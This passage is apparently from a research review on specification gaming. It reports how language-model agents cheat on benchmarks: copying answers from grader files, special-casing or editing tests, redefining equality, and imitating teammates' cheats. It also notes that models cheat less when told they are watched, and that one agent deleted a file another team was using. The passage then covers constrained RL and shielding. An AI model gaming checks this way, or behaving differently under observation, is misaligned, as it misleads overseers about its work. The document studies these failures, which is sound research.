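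Another case comes close to a before-and-after comparison. Simulated humanoid robots usually learn to walk under a rule that ends the attempt when the torso drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues report that Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for as many different gaits as possible, classified by how long each foot touched the ground. The researchers had assumed that a gait with no foot contact was impossible. Without the rule, the robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and barely using its feet. Restoring the rule would exclude this gait. But the researchers were looking for variety, so the result was a pleasant surprise and did no harm.

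An agent may not use an exploit even when it is available. OpenAI trained agents to play Minecraft by first imitating videos of human players and then learning from rewards for obtaining items. An agent could make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. An agent that started from the general imitation model learned this trick and failed to make even the simple tools it needed to progress. Another agent started from a model specialised in the first few minutes of human play, when people reliably make those tools, and it avoided this problem. Both agents had the same mouse and keyboard controls, and the researchers attribute the difference to the second agent's existing strong tendency to craft items properly.

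Cases like these show that agents can exploit an overlooked freedom, but not how often they do. Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising and do not claim to cover the field. Nobody collects the simulations in which an agent had a loophole and didn't use it. Even the frequency of a famous case is easy to misjudge. Dharna and colleagues write that hiders who ran off behind a wall would always win, which could suggest that this was the normal result on an open field. Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised the work, reports that hiders learned to run endlessly with a box only "in rare cases".

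### Language models with four moves

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied gaming by agents whose freedom of action was small and constant. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine simple puzzles from 2017, so that language models could play them as text. The agent can move up, down, left or right. In five of the puzzles, the reward it observes differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wants.

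Agents can game a reward even when they have only four moves available. In a tomato-watering puzzle, the agent can use a bucket that makes all the plants look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden one. In a boat-racing puzzle, the same model stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the reward for crossing an arrow, and made no progress around the track.

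Some of this probably doesn't count as specification gaming. The prompts described the grid and the four moves but gave no goal or scoring rules, so the models had to guess what they were supposed to do. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its average hidden reward in the boat race rose from −9 to 22. A third model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, worked out the task without being told and scored 48.

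The training experiments are better evidence because the models in them did learn from the observed reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained four models with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. In one puzzle, taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden reward. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one. In the boat race, the two larger models settled into the back-and-forth loop, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0.

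They then tried giving credit for individual steps instead of whole games, prompting the model to explore, showing it its last ten moves instead of two, and rewarding it for more varied output. None of these changes removed the exploits. Their explanation is that a language model is competent enough to spot a nearby reward immediately, so training reinforces pursuing it before the model has tried anything better.

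In Çağatan and Zhao's own figures, training on the observed reward substantially improved the largest model's hidden reward in the supervisor puzzle and the boat race, from about −63 and −29 respectively. The observed reward improved even more, which created a gap between the two. These results are more favorable than their conclusion that such training fails to improve hidden performance and can make it worse.

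In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of about 24 by completing laps, slightly more than the trained models earned by going back and forth. As in the rounding test, policies with nearly equal observed rewards had very different true values, and training happened to produce a bad policy.

Because every agent had the same four moves, the study can't show whether more freedom of action would have made gaming more or less common. This would be easy to test in the boat race. If agents couldn't return to the square they had just left, the two-square loop would be impossible, but they could still complete laps, and both rewards would stay the same.

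## Do language-model agents game more with more tools, access and steps?

Language-model agents usually game less when designers limit which files they can read or change. The evidence on tools and steps is weaker because most experiments that added them also changed something else, and in one case an added option greatly reduced gaming. Models with identical tools and access also game at very different rates, and one sentence of instructions can affect gaming as much as a set of restrictions.

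### Access to files

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models a command line, a Python interpreter and permission to read and write files, but no internet connection. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison between levels of access is still useful. Their tasks included cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. Every task had an honest solution, and Thaman planted no shortcuts. The agents could game the tasks because grading scripts and related files were kept where they could read them, a common practice in AI testing.

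In one task, the agent had to find the identifiers of certain requests in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the task folder's contents, found a grader's file that already contained the identifiers, and copied them in two calls. When Thaman removed that file from the agent's view, o3 solved the task honestly.

Thaman tried four defences, first separately and then together.

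| Defence | What changes | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% |
| Protected evaluation boundaries | The agent can't alter the grading files, and the grader rejects malformed answers | 3.8% |
| Reduced file access | The agent sees only the files it needs for the current step | 4.1% |
| Step verification | The grader checks that the agent really did each step | 4.4% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | File names or codes change from run to run, so results are harder to forge | 5.2% |
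| All four | | 0.8% |

The models completed 83.2 percent of tasks without the defences and 82.8 percent with all four, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of tasks completed honestly may have risen, because a copied answer like o3's counted as a success.

Only part of the improvement comes from giving agents less freedom. Hiding files and write-protecting the grader limit what an agent can do, while step verification and randomised outputs mainly correct the proxy by changing what the grader accepts. The protected boundaries do some of each. Reduced file access is therefore the cleanest test of latitude of the four defences, and it removed 37 percent of the exploits by itself. No single defence removed half. The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the combined reduction of 5.7, so some exploits must have been vulnerable to more than one defence.

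In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) varied agents' access to a program's tests. They took problems from LiveCodeBench (short programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (bugs in real software) and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, either by changing the expected answer in one test (the "one-off" version) or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one (the "conflicting" version). They told the models to prioritize the instructions over the tests, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

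By default, the agents could read and edit the tests, although the prompt prohibited editing. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on SWE-bench fell to nearly zero. This was almost inevitable, because an agent that can't see a wrong test has little chance of guessing the result it requires. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable problems, probably because tests help a programmer work out what the code should do.

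Read-only tests restored the honest scores and stopped agents from passing by editing the tests. This worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly that way. But an agent can pass a wrong test without editing it. It can write a special case for the exact input being tested, count how often the test calls a function and change the answer on the second call, or redefine "equals" so that every comparison succeeds. GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all of these methods, so read-only tests prevented a smaller share of their cheating.

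### Shortcuts in material the agent needs

File permissions do little to prevent gaming when the shortcut is in the data the agent has to use. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to write programs that predict values in a table. The instructions let the agents edit only the prediction program during the experiments, and the scoring program was read-only. In one of the three tasks, each row belonged to an entity, such as a user, and its value was the sum of a part predictable from the other columns, an offset specific to that entity, and noise. The same entities appeared in the training data and the public test data, so an agent could score very well by averaging each entity's training values. The same program did much worse on a hidden test with new entities.

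Language-model judges classified 57.1 percent of all runs as reward hacking, and 82.5 percent of runs on the task with shared users. No file restriction could have prevented this, because the agents had to read the training data to do the task.

Some of these runs may not be gaming in any ordinary sense. A shop making predictions about its existing customers should use their past purchases, and in half the runs the instructions asked only for the best score. In the other half, Prasad and colleagues added a warning against such shortcuts, including overlap between entities. The rate was 60.2 percent without the warning and 54.0 percent with it, so unclear instructions can't be the main explanation.

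Making an exploit harder can reduce gaming even if the exploit remains possible. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* hid the solution to a Wordle game at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the solution file was. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and buried among many folders, with the key stored elsewhere. The agents had a decryption tool and could reach the answer at every level, but they did so less often as the effort required increased. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file every time at the easiest level and never at any other. However, models could reasonably take the easiest level's prompt as an invitation to open the file, so that level may overstate how readily they cheat.

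### More tools and more attempts

Zhong and colleagues compared two scaffolds, meaning the software that connects a model to its tools. For the LiveCodeBench problems, the minimal scaffold had no tools and allowed ten turns. The full one added a command line, Python, a text editor and a tool for recording thoughts, and allowed 25 turns. Most models cheated more with the full scaffold, even when their honest scores fell. The main exception was o3.

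The SWE-bench comparison is better controlled in one respect, because both scaffolds allowed 50 turns. The full scaffold again increased both cheating and honest performance. The increase in cheating is hard to attribute to a wider range of possible actions, because the minimal scaffold already included a command line, which lets an agent edit any file and run any program that the extra tools could. Zhong and colleagues suspect that models cheat more with tools because developers mostly train them in scaffolds that have tools. If so, the tools matter partly because they make the setting resemble training.

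When Prasad and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from their developers' own coding software to a shared scaffold called OpenCode, the gaming rate rose by 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.2 for Sonnet. Neither change was statistically significant. All the scaffolds let the agent edit and run code, so the comparison provides little evidence about agents with many more or far fewer tools. Testing Wang and Huang's prediction about tool count would require giving one model progressively larger toolsets, which none of these experiments did.

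Allowing several submissions with feedback had a modest effect. Averaged over the models, it raised the pass rate on solvable SWE-bench problems from 80 to 83 percent and the cheating rate on the conflicting version from 33 to 38 percent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more willing to cheat after their honest attempts fail.

More recent evidence counts against that explanation, at least for short problems. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench, allowing up to 30 turns and three submissions. The typical cheat came on the fourth turn. In 16 of 55 cases, the agent wrote the cheat into its first version of the program, before running any tests. A longer series of failed tests predicted cheating no better than chance. The agents apparently read the tests, noticed the contradiction and immediately wrote code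 to fit it. Repeated failure may matter more when agents repair large programs.

Ghosh also gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a second command line, falsely described as private and unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks with the second command line and on 6 of 60 without it, and wrote none of the four cheats through it. The ordinary command line could already do the same things, so the second one added only apparent secrecy. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate increase in cheating.

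### Longer chains of work

Thaman joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps, each using the output of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more common in chains of up to four. They became much more common at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly in longer chains.

The tasks can't show that length itself makes agents misbehave, because the longer chains also include work the agent can't check. In the first four steps of every chain, an agent can check its own work, for example by confirming that a file has the right format or that the number of records matches. The grader judges the fifth step by criteria the agent can't see, such as how well its model predicts hidden data. Uncheckable work therefore appears in every chain of five or more steps and in no shorter chain. Thaman attributes the jump to this loss of self-verification. The levelling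 off at six and seven steps fits that explanation better than a steady effect of length.

The gradual rise before the jump may partly reflect that longer chains give an agent more chances to cheat. Thaman scored each chain as a single run and counted it as an exploit if it contained at least one. An agent with a constant 1 percent chance of cheating at each step would therefore cheat in 2.0 percent of two-step chains and 6.8 percent of seven-step chains.

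Thaman also built chains from very small tasks, such as validating dates or counting functions, where an agent can check its answers. Exploits followed the same general trend, but only 2.3 percent of five-step chains contained one, compared with 8.1 percent of the main chains. Chain length may therefore have some effect of its own, although the trend could also arise because longer chains give an agent more chances to exploit. A better test would move the step with hidden criteria to second place in some chains, omit it from others, and report exploits per step.

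Longer chains also contain more work, so they don't show what happens when an agent gets more time or turns for the same job. That is closer to what a designer decides when setting a step limit.

### An extra option that reduced gaming

In the main ImpossibleBench experiments, an agent whose submission failed received the test results and had to keep going. On SWE-bench, the agent's prompt included an instruction to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, but the agent had no way to end the run. Zhong and colleagues then let the agent end the run immediately by submitting a set phrase that flagged the task for human attention.

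On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Scores on the solvable problems fell slightly.

The agents could still use every cheat and could now also flag a task, yet they gamed far less. An agent that optimised only for passing tests would have ignored the new option, because flagging a task doesn't pass any. GPT-5 and o3 must therefore also have given some weight to their instructions, which the original setup gave them no good way to act on. The idealised optimisers in the formal results, by contrast, always choose the policy with the highest proxy score.

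The new option may not be the only cause of the 45-point drop in cheating, because it came with extra instructions and an agent that used it made fewer attempts. But repeated submissions had raised cheating by only five points on average, so fewer attempts are unlikely to account for the drop.

### Access to examples of cheating

An agent that is able to cheat may not think of it until it sees another agent's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Most agents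 copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, where they had no ready-made answer to copy. Seventy percent did so, compared with 32 percent of agents that had previously seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

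An agent's memory of its own past work can have a similar effect. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. They often needed several games to discover and use the solution file, but an agent that had used it once almost always did so again. Part of this pattern may arise because the agent is more prone to cheating throughout some runs than others. Limiting how long an agent works might still prevent the first discovery, but a limit imposed after that would also have to clear the agent's memory.

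### The same freedom, different models

Thaman's benchmark includes two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. With the same tools and tasks, V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. This 23-fold difference is larger than the eightfold reduction from all four of Thaman's defences. Their later training differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was the cause.

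More capable models do not always cheat more. On Ghosh's impossible tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 21.7 percent of runs, while the more capable Opus 5.5 cheated in 2.8 percent and the smaller Haiku 5.5 in 1.7 percent. All 55 cheats were special cases written into the solution. The agents could also edit the tests, and in a few runs Sonnet changed one and then restored it, but no cheating run ended with an edited test. Making the tests read-only, which had worked so well on Opus 4.1, would therefore have prevented few if any of these cheats.

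A sentence added to the prompt was far more effective. Ghosh tried four on Sonnet 5.5, using the same 60 tasks each time.

| What the added sentence said | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript and look for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

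Sonnet solved 28 or 29 of 30 solvable problems under every wording, so the sentences didn't noticeably impair its honest work. The most effective sentence names the exact exploit Sonnet used, so a designer would have to know the exploit to write it. The notice about recording doesn't mention any exploit, but it still prevented most of the cheating. Ghosh also tried the AI-reviewer notice on Haiku 5.5, but Haiku cheated on only two tasks without the notice and one with it, too few to draw a firm conclusion. Ghosh tested the other three sentences only on Sonnet, and all the tasks were short programming puzzles.

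In other tests, the effect of instructions has ranged from very large to almost none. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 percent on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, but only from 66 to 54 percent on the SWE-bench ones. In *BAITBENCH*, the rule against shortcuts lowered GPT-5.4's rate by 24 points and had no clear effect on four other models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges with increasingly severe warnings. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent overall but rose for four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

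Sometimes the model may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess as a test of "your ability", with the chess program Stockfish available on the same computer. Astra used Stockfish in all 20 games. After Hoang added a definition of the model's ability as what it can work out by its own thinking, Astra used Stockfish in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but the change is too large to dismiss. The definition clarified what Astra was allowed to do (its nominal latitude) without changing what it was able to do (its effective latitude).

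Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the widest recent comparison of models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal (2026) reports 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The models faced the same scenarios, so differences in the access the tasks provided can't explain this range.

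Faisal also describes a case that no simple restriction would have prevented. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent could not have done the job without permission to delete files.

A model that rarely cheats in tests may cheat more in ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but it suggests that some newer models behave better when they know they are being tested.

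Scores from different tests are not directly comparable because the tests use different criteria for gaming. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. The *BAITBENCH* judges could count a program as reward hacking because it failed on new data, even if the agent had broken no rule.

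### Do harder tasks lead to more gaming?

Two of the benchmarks suggest that agents game more when they have more tools, access and steps, but ImpossibleBench suggests the opposite. Thaman made harder versions of each task, with more data, tighter limits and stricter checks, so that an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 0 to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13.9 to 22.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

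*Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested five models on three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, and gaming increased with each level for most combinations of model and puzzle. The researchers made Wordle harder by reducing the number of guesses from six to two, but reading files never counted as a turn, so the limit restricted honest moves and not dishonest ones. Limiting an agent's steps to make it safer could likewise increase gaming if the limit mainly restricts legitimate work.

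Zhong and colleagues expected more cheating on harder tasks, but found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy SWE-bench problems than on the impossible versions of hard ones. They point out that a hard problem may involve several files, and that an agent may need to understand the code before it can cheat.

These findings are compatible if agents respond to how hard the exploit is compared with the honest solution. In Thaman's tasks and in the puzzles, the honest route became harder while the shortcut changed little. In ImpossibleBench, no honest route leads to a pass at any level of difficulty, so a more complicated problem mainly makes cheating harder. The *BAITBENCH* results also fit this account. The gaming rate fell from 70.7 to 47.9 percent as the datasets grew from 100 to 100,000 rows, and Prasad and colleagues think this is because an honest pattern is easier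 to find in more data. The task with shared users was an exception, perhaps because averaging each user's values remained the easiest way to get a high score.

Ghosh's results show that the difficulty of an exploit can greatly affect how often a model cheats. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 problems with one wrong test, where adding one special case was enough to pass. It passed none of the 90 problems with contradictory tests, where passing would have required giving two different answers for the same input.

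## Do hard limits on actions stop gaming or move it elsewhere?

Hard limits stop the kinds of gaming they cover, but an agent that searches thoroughly can move to any route they leave open that scores better than doing the task as intended. How much the limits help depends on how fully a designer can describe what the agent must not do, and on how many such routes remain. A designer can impose limits by training the agent to keep a measured unwanted effect below a ceiling, or by blocking unsafe actions before the agent carries them out.

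### Maximising reward under a cost limit

Constrained reinforcement learning gives an agent a reward to maximise and one or more costs to keep low. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the model adds a cost function and a limit to the usual states, actions and rewards. If P(π) is the proxy score of a policy π, C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit, the agent's problem is to

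maximise P(π) over all policies π in Π with C(π) ≤ d

A hard limit reduces the set of policies an agent can use without changing the proxy. A designer concerned about several kinds of harm can measure and limit each one separately.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training. If trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

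The adjustable fine is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. The agent trains on its reward minus λ times its cost, and after each round the training process updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (C(π) − d))

The fine rises while the agent's cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but it never goes below zero. The step size α sets how quickly the fine changes.

Suppose a driving style x earns a reward of 12x − x² and causes x collisions per thousand trips, the limit is 2 collisions per thousand trips, and α is 1. With a fine of λ per collision, the car's reward minus fines is highest at x = 6 − λ/2.

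| Round | Fine per collision | Collisions | Earnings before fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.5 | 23.75 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 21.94 |
| Eventually | 8 | 2 | 20 |

The designer never had to guess that the right fine was 8. But the car broke the limit in every round before the fine reached that level, which matters if it is learning on real roads. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that the method is guaranteed to reach the best permitted policy only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

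### From Constrained Policy Optimization to Safety Gym

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to keep agents close to the limit throughout training. At each step, their algorithm, CPO, considers only policies similar to the current one, estimates which of them stay within the limit, and picks the one with the most reward from those. It also recalculates the multiplier from scratch at each step instead of adjusting the old one.

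In one test of CPO, a simulated robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In another, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO held the constraint cost close to its limit, while an older method, which gradually adjusts a penalty multiplier, often corrected too much or too little. With a four-legged robot, the older method roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run, after about 350 rounds of training. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. A penalty that is large enough for a less skilled agent can thus become too small once the agent learns a new skill.

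Fixed fines did even worse. In the same running task, robots trained with a fine of 1 earned a lot of reward but ran up enormous costs, and robots trained with a fine of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

CPO's guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Achiam and colleagues proved that the cost after each step is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest permitted change in the policy, γ is again the weight on the future, and ε is the largest average effect, in any state, that letting the new policy choose one action has on future cost. With a δ of 0.01, a γ of 0.99 and an ε of only 0.1, the formula allows a cost 140 above the limit. The bound limits how large violations can get in a single step, but for far-sighted agents it does little to show that they will be small.

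Harder tests soon reversed the ranking of the two methods. OpenAI built Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared CPO with two standard training methods, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrange multiplier. They allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run. The table shows averages over all 18 tasks, as percentages of the result for PPO without a limit.

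| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 100 | 100 |
| TRPO, no limit | 109 | 113 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 24 | 2.6 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 33 | 1.8 |
| CPO | 78 | 59 |

The multiplier methods nearly met the limit but lost two thirds or more of the reward. CPO earned more reward, largely because it broke the limit so often. With the four-legged robot, it exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors. They tuned every method by hand and ran each only three times per task, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

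*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) explains that CPO tends to swing back and forth across the limit because its cost estimates are noisy and because the limit doesn't influence training until the policy is close to it. The paper proposes searching only among nearby policies that are also safe, so that the limit affects training earlier. *CSPO* (2026) describes C-TRPO, a 2025 method of this kind that ignores reward and works only on lowering the cost whenever the policy becomes unsafe.

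### What a limit on average cost allows

Most of these methods limit the average cost, which can stay low despite rare disasters. A limit of 1 permits a policy whose cost is 0 in 99 percent of episodes and 100 in the rest, or one whose cost is 1,000 in one episode out of a thousand and 0 in the others.

| Policy | Average cost | Episodes costing more than 10 | Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | Worst episode |
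|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 every time | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Costs 100 in 1% of episodes | 1 | 1% | 20 | 100 |
| Costs 1,000 in 0.1% of episodes | 1 | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 |

Ray and colleagues mention alternatives that researchers have tried. One limits the probability of a costly episode, but in this example that measure makes the third policy look ten times safer than the second, even though the third policy's disasters are ten times worse. Another limits the average cost of the worst episodes, which flags both spiky policies but doesn't distinguish between them.

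Rare costs are also hard to measure. For most of the Safety Gym tasks, each round of training used 30 episodes. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 1 percent of episodes would show no cost at all in 74 percent of such rounds, and the multiplier would fall each time. In most of the other rounds, a single bad episode would raise the average cost to 3.3, above a limit of 1, and the multiplier would jump. The penalty would be about right on average but would keep swinging up and down.

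Recent work increasingly applies limits to individual moments instead of whole episodes. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars that uses a separate multiplier for each state, so careful driving on an empty road can't make up for recklessness at a junction. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the agent to stay inside a defined safe region at every time step.

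For specification gaming, a designer can often avoid the averaging problem by setting the limit to zero. If costs are never negative, an average of zero means that essentially every episode has zero cost. A zero limit works well for deliberate acts such as altering a test, which an agent can always refrain from. It works less well for collisions, because even a careful driver has some. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps rising until the penalty far outweighs the reward.

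A limit with some slack also leaves the proxy hackable in the formal sense. If one policy stays strictly under the limit, so do slightly different policies, so the permitted set contains an open set and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies. The limit may exclude the worst outcomes, but it can't make an ordinary flawed objective safe.

### Removing unsafe actions

Action masking is the simplest way to enforce a rule at every step. Before the agent chooses, the software sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero. With masking, a chess program never has to learn that a bishop can't move like a knight. Masking works well if a designer can tell from the current state alone whether an action is acceptable.

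Some actions are harmless in themselves but make later harm unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, so a rule that forbids only the last metre takes effect too late. The paper proposes a "shield", a program that works out such consequences in advance and interferes only if an action could lead to a violation.

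The main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open.

The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 93 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second would bring the tank to 99 if nobody used any water. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3. Between those levels, the agent can open or close the valve freely as long as it follows the three-second rule.

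Alshiekh and colleagues find such rules automatically by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its environment, which may do anything the designer's model allows. An algorithm finds every state from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, however the environment behaves. The shield then permits only actions that are guaranteed to lead to another such state. Even for this small tank, the game has 602 states.

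A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing any unsafe choice with a safe one. Engineers can add the second kind to a finished system that wasn't built to work with a shield. However, the agent may then keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Some systems replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. The self-driving framework describes a "safety layer" that predicts how unsafe an action is with a simple learned formula and, if the prediction is over a limit, makes the smallest change that brings it under. A car that tries to accelerate at 0.8 when the estimated safe maximum is 0.5 will accelerate at 0.5. This is sensible if the estimate is right, but if the true maximum is 0.4, the car will still slightly exceed it.

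### What a shield must know

A shield can guarantee safety only if its designer supplies an exact description of what must never happen and a model that includes everything the environment might do. The shield must also be able to observe whatever the rules refer to, such as the water level. The model can be rough as long as it errs on the side of caution, but Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds if the real environment does something the model excludes. For example, if the pipe actually delivered 3 litres per second, the shield would allow the valve to open at 93 litres, which could bring the tank to 102.

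Designers rarely have such a model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds one from data. It estimates a range for each unknown probability, wide enough to contain the true value with high confidence, and designs the shield for the worst case within those ranges. The shield also tracks how much more risk the agent is allowed to take.

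Suppose the designer accepts a 5 percent chance of a violation over the whole run. An action leads either to a safe state or to a risky one, from which even the most careful policy has an 8 percent chance of a violation. If the data show only that the action leads to the risky state between 30 and 70 percent of the time, the worst-case chance of a violation is 5.6 percent, and the shield doesn't let the agent choose the action with probability 1. If more data narrow the range to between 45 and 55 percent, the worst case falls to 4.4 percent, and the shield allows that choice. Better knowledge of the environment therefore gives the agent more freedom at the same level of safety.

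Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits every policy that is safe in the worst case and no others. The guarantee holds with high confidence during both training and use. Lagrangian methods often work well in practice but don't guarantee safety at any particular time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also found in experiments that shields built from single best estimates of the probabilities could break the safety requirement, while their own shields met it and allowed more reward as the data grew.

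These guarantees cover only the harms specified in the rules. Suppose the agent in the tank example is rewarded according to an energy meter that misreads when the valve switches at a particular rhythm. The agent could game the meter without spilling any water, even with the shield working perfectly. The approach also looks hard to extend to language-model agents. A cautious model of a water tank fits on a page, but a shield based on a cautious model of everything a command line can do would probably have to block most useful commands.

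### A constraint is itself a specification

Ray and colleagues address a related criticism of constrained reinforcement learning, which is that constraints just move the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function. Designers have to write both, and they can make mistakes in either.

Safety Gym contains small examples of how a cost function can miss harm. One of its easier tasks puts a fragile vase in the room but assigns no cost to hitting it, so a robot can smash the vase and still have a perfect safety record. The experiments also assign a cost of 1 to any unsafe step, regardless of how many things the robot hits. These were deliberate simplifications in a benchmark, but a designer could leave the same gaps by accident.

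An agent also has an incentive to exploit such gaps whenever the limit reduces its reward. In the car example, the final fine is 8 per collision, so the car saves 8 whether it avoids a collision or has one that the detector misses. If the detector missed all light knocks, and the car could keep every knock light, the car could return to its original driving style and earn 36 instead of 20. The measure used to enforce the limit becomes a second proxy, and the incentive to game it grows with the multiplier.

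Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human feedback, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that it helps to separate what an agent should do from what it must not do. An agent can learn little about assembling one product from a reward for assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies in any factory. Safety requirements also usually have a point beyond which further improvement hardly matters, and a limit can express that point, unlike a reward.

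This reply seems right for familiar physical dangers, such as hitting someone, which people can describe without knowing how an agent might cause them. It is less convincing for specification gaming. A rule against raising the score in ways the designer would not approve of only restates the true objective, which the designer could not write down. In practice, designers ban the particular tricks they have seen. Doing so in Osei's cleaning gridworld would have left the second exploit open.

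### The nearest unblocked strategy

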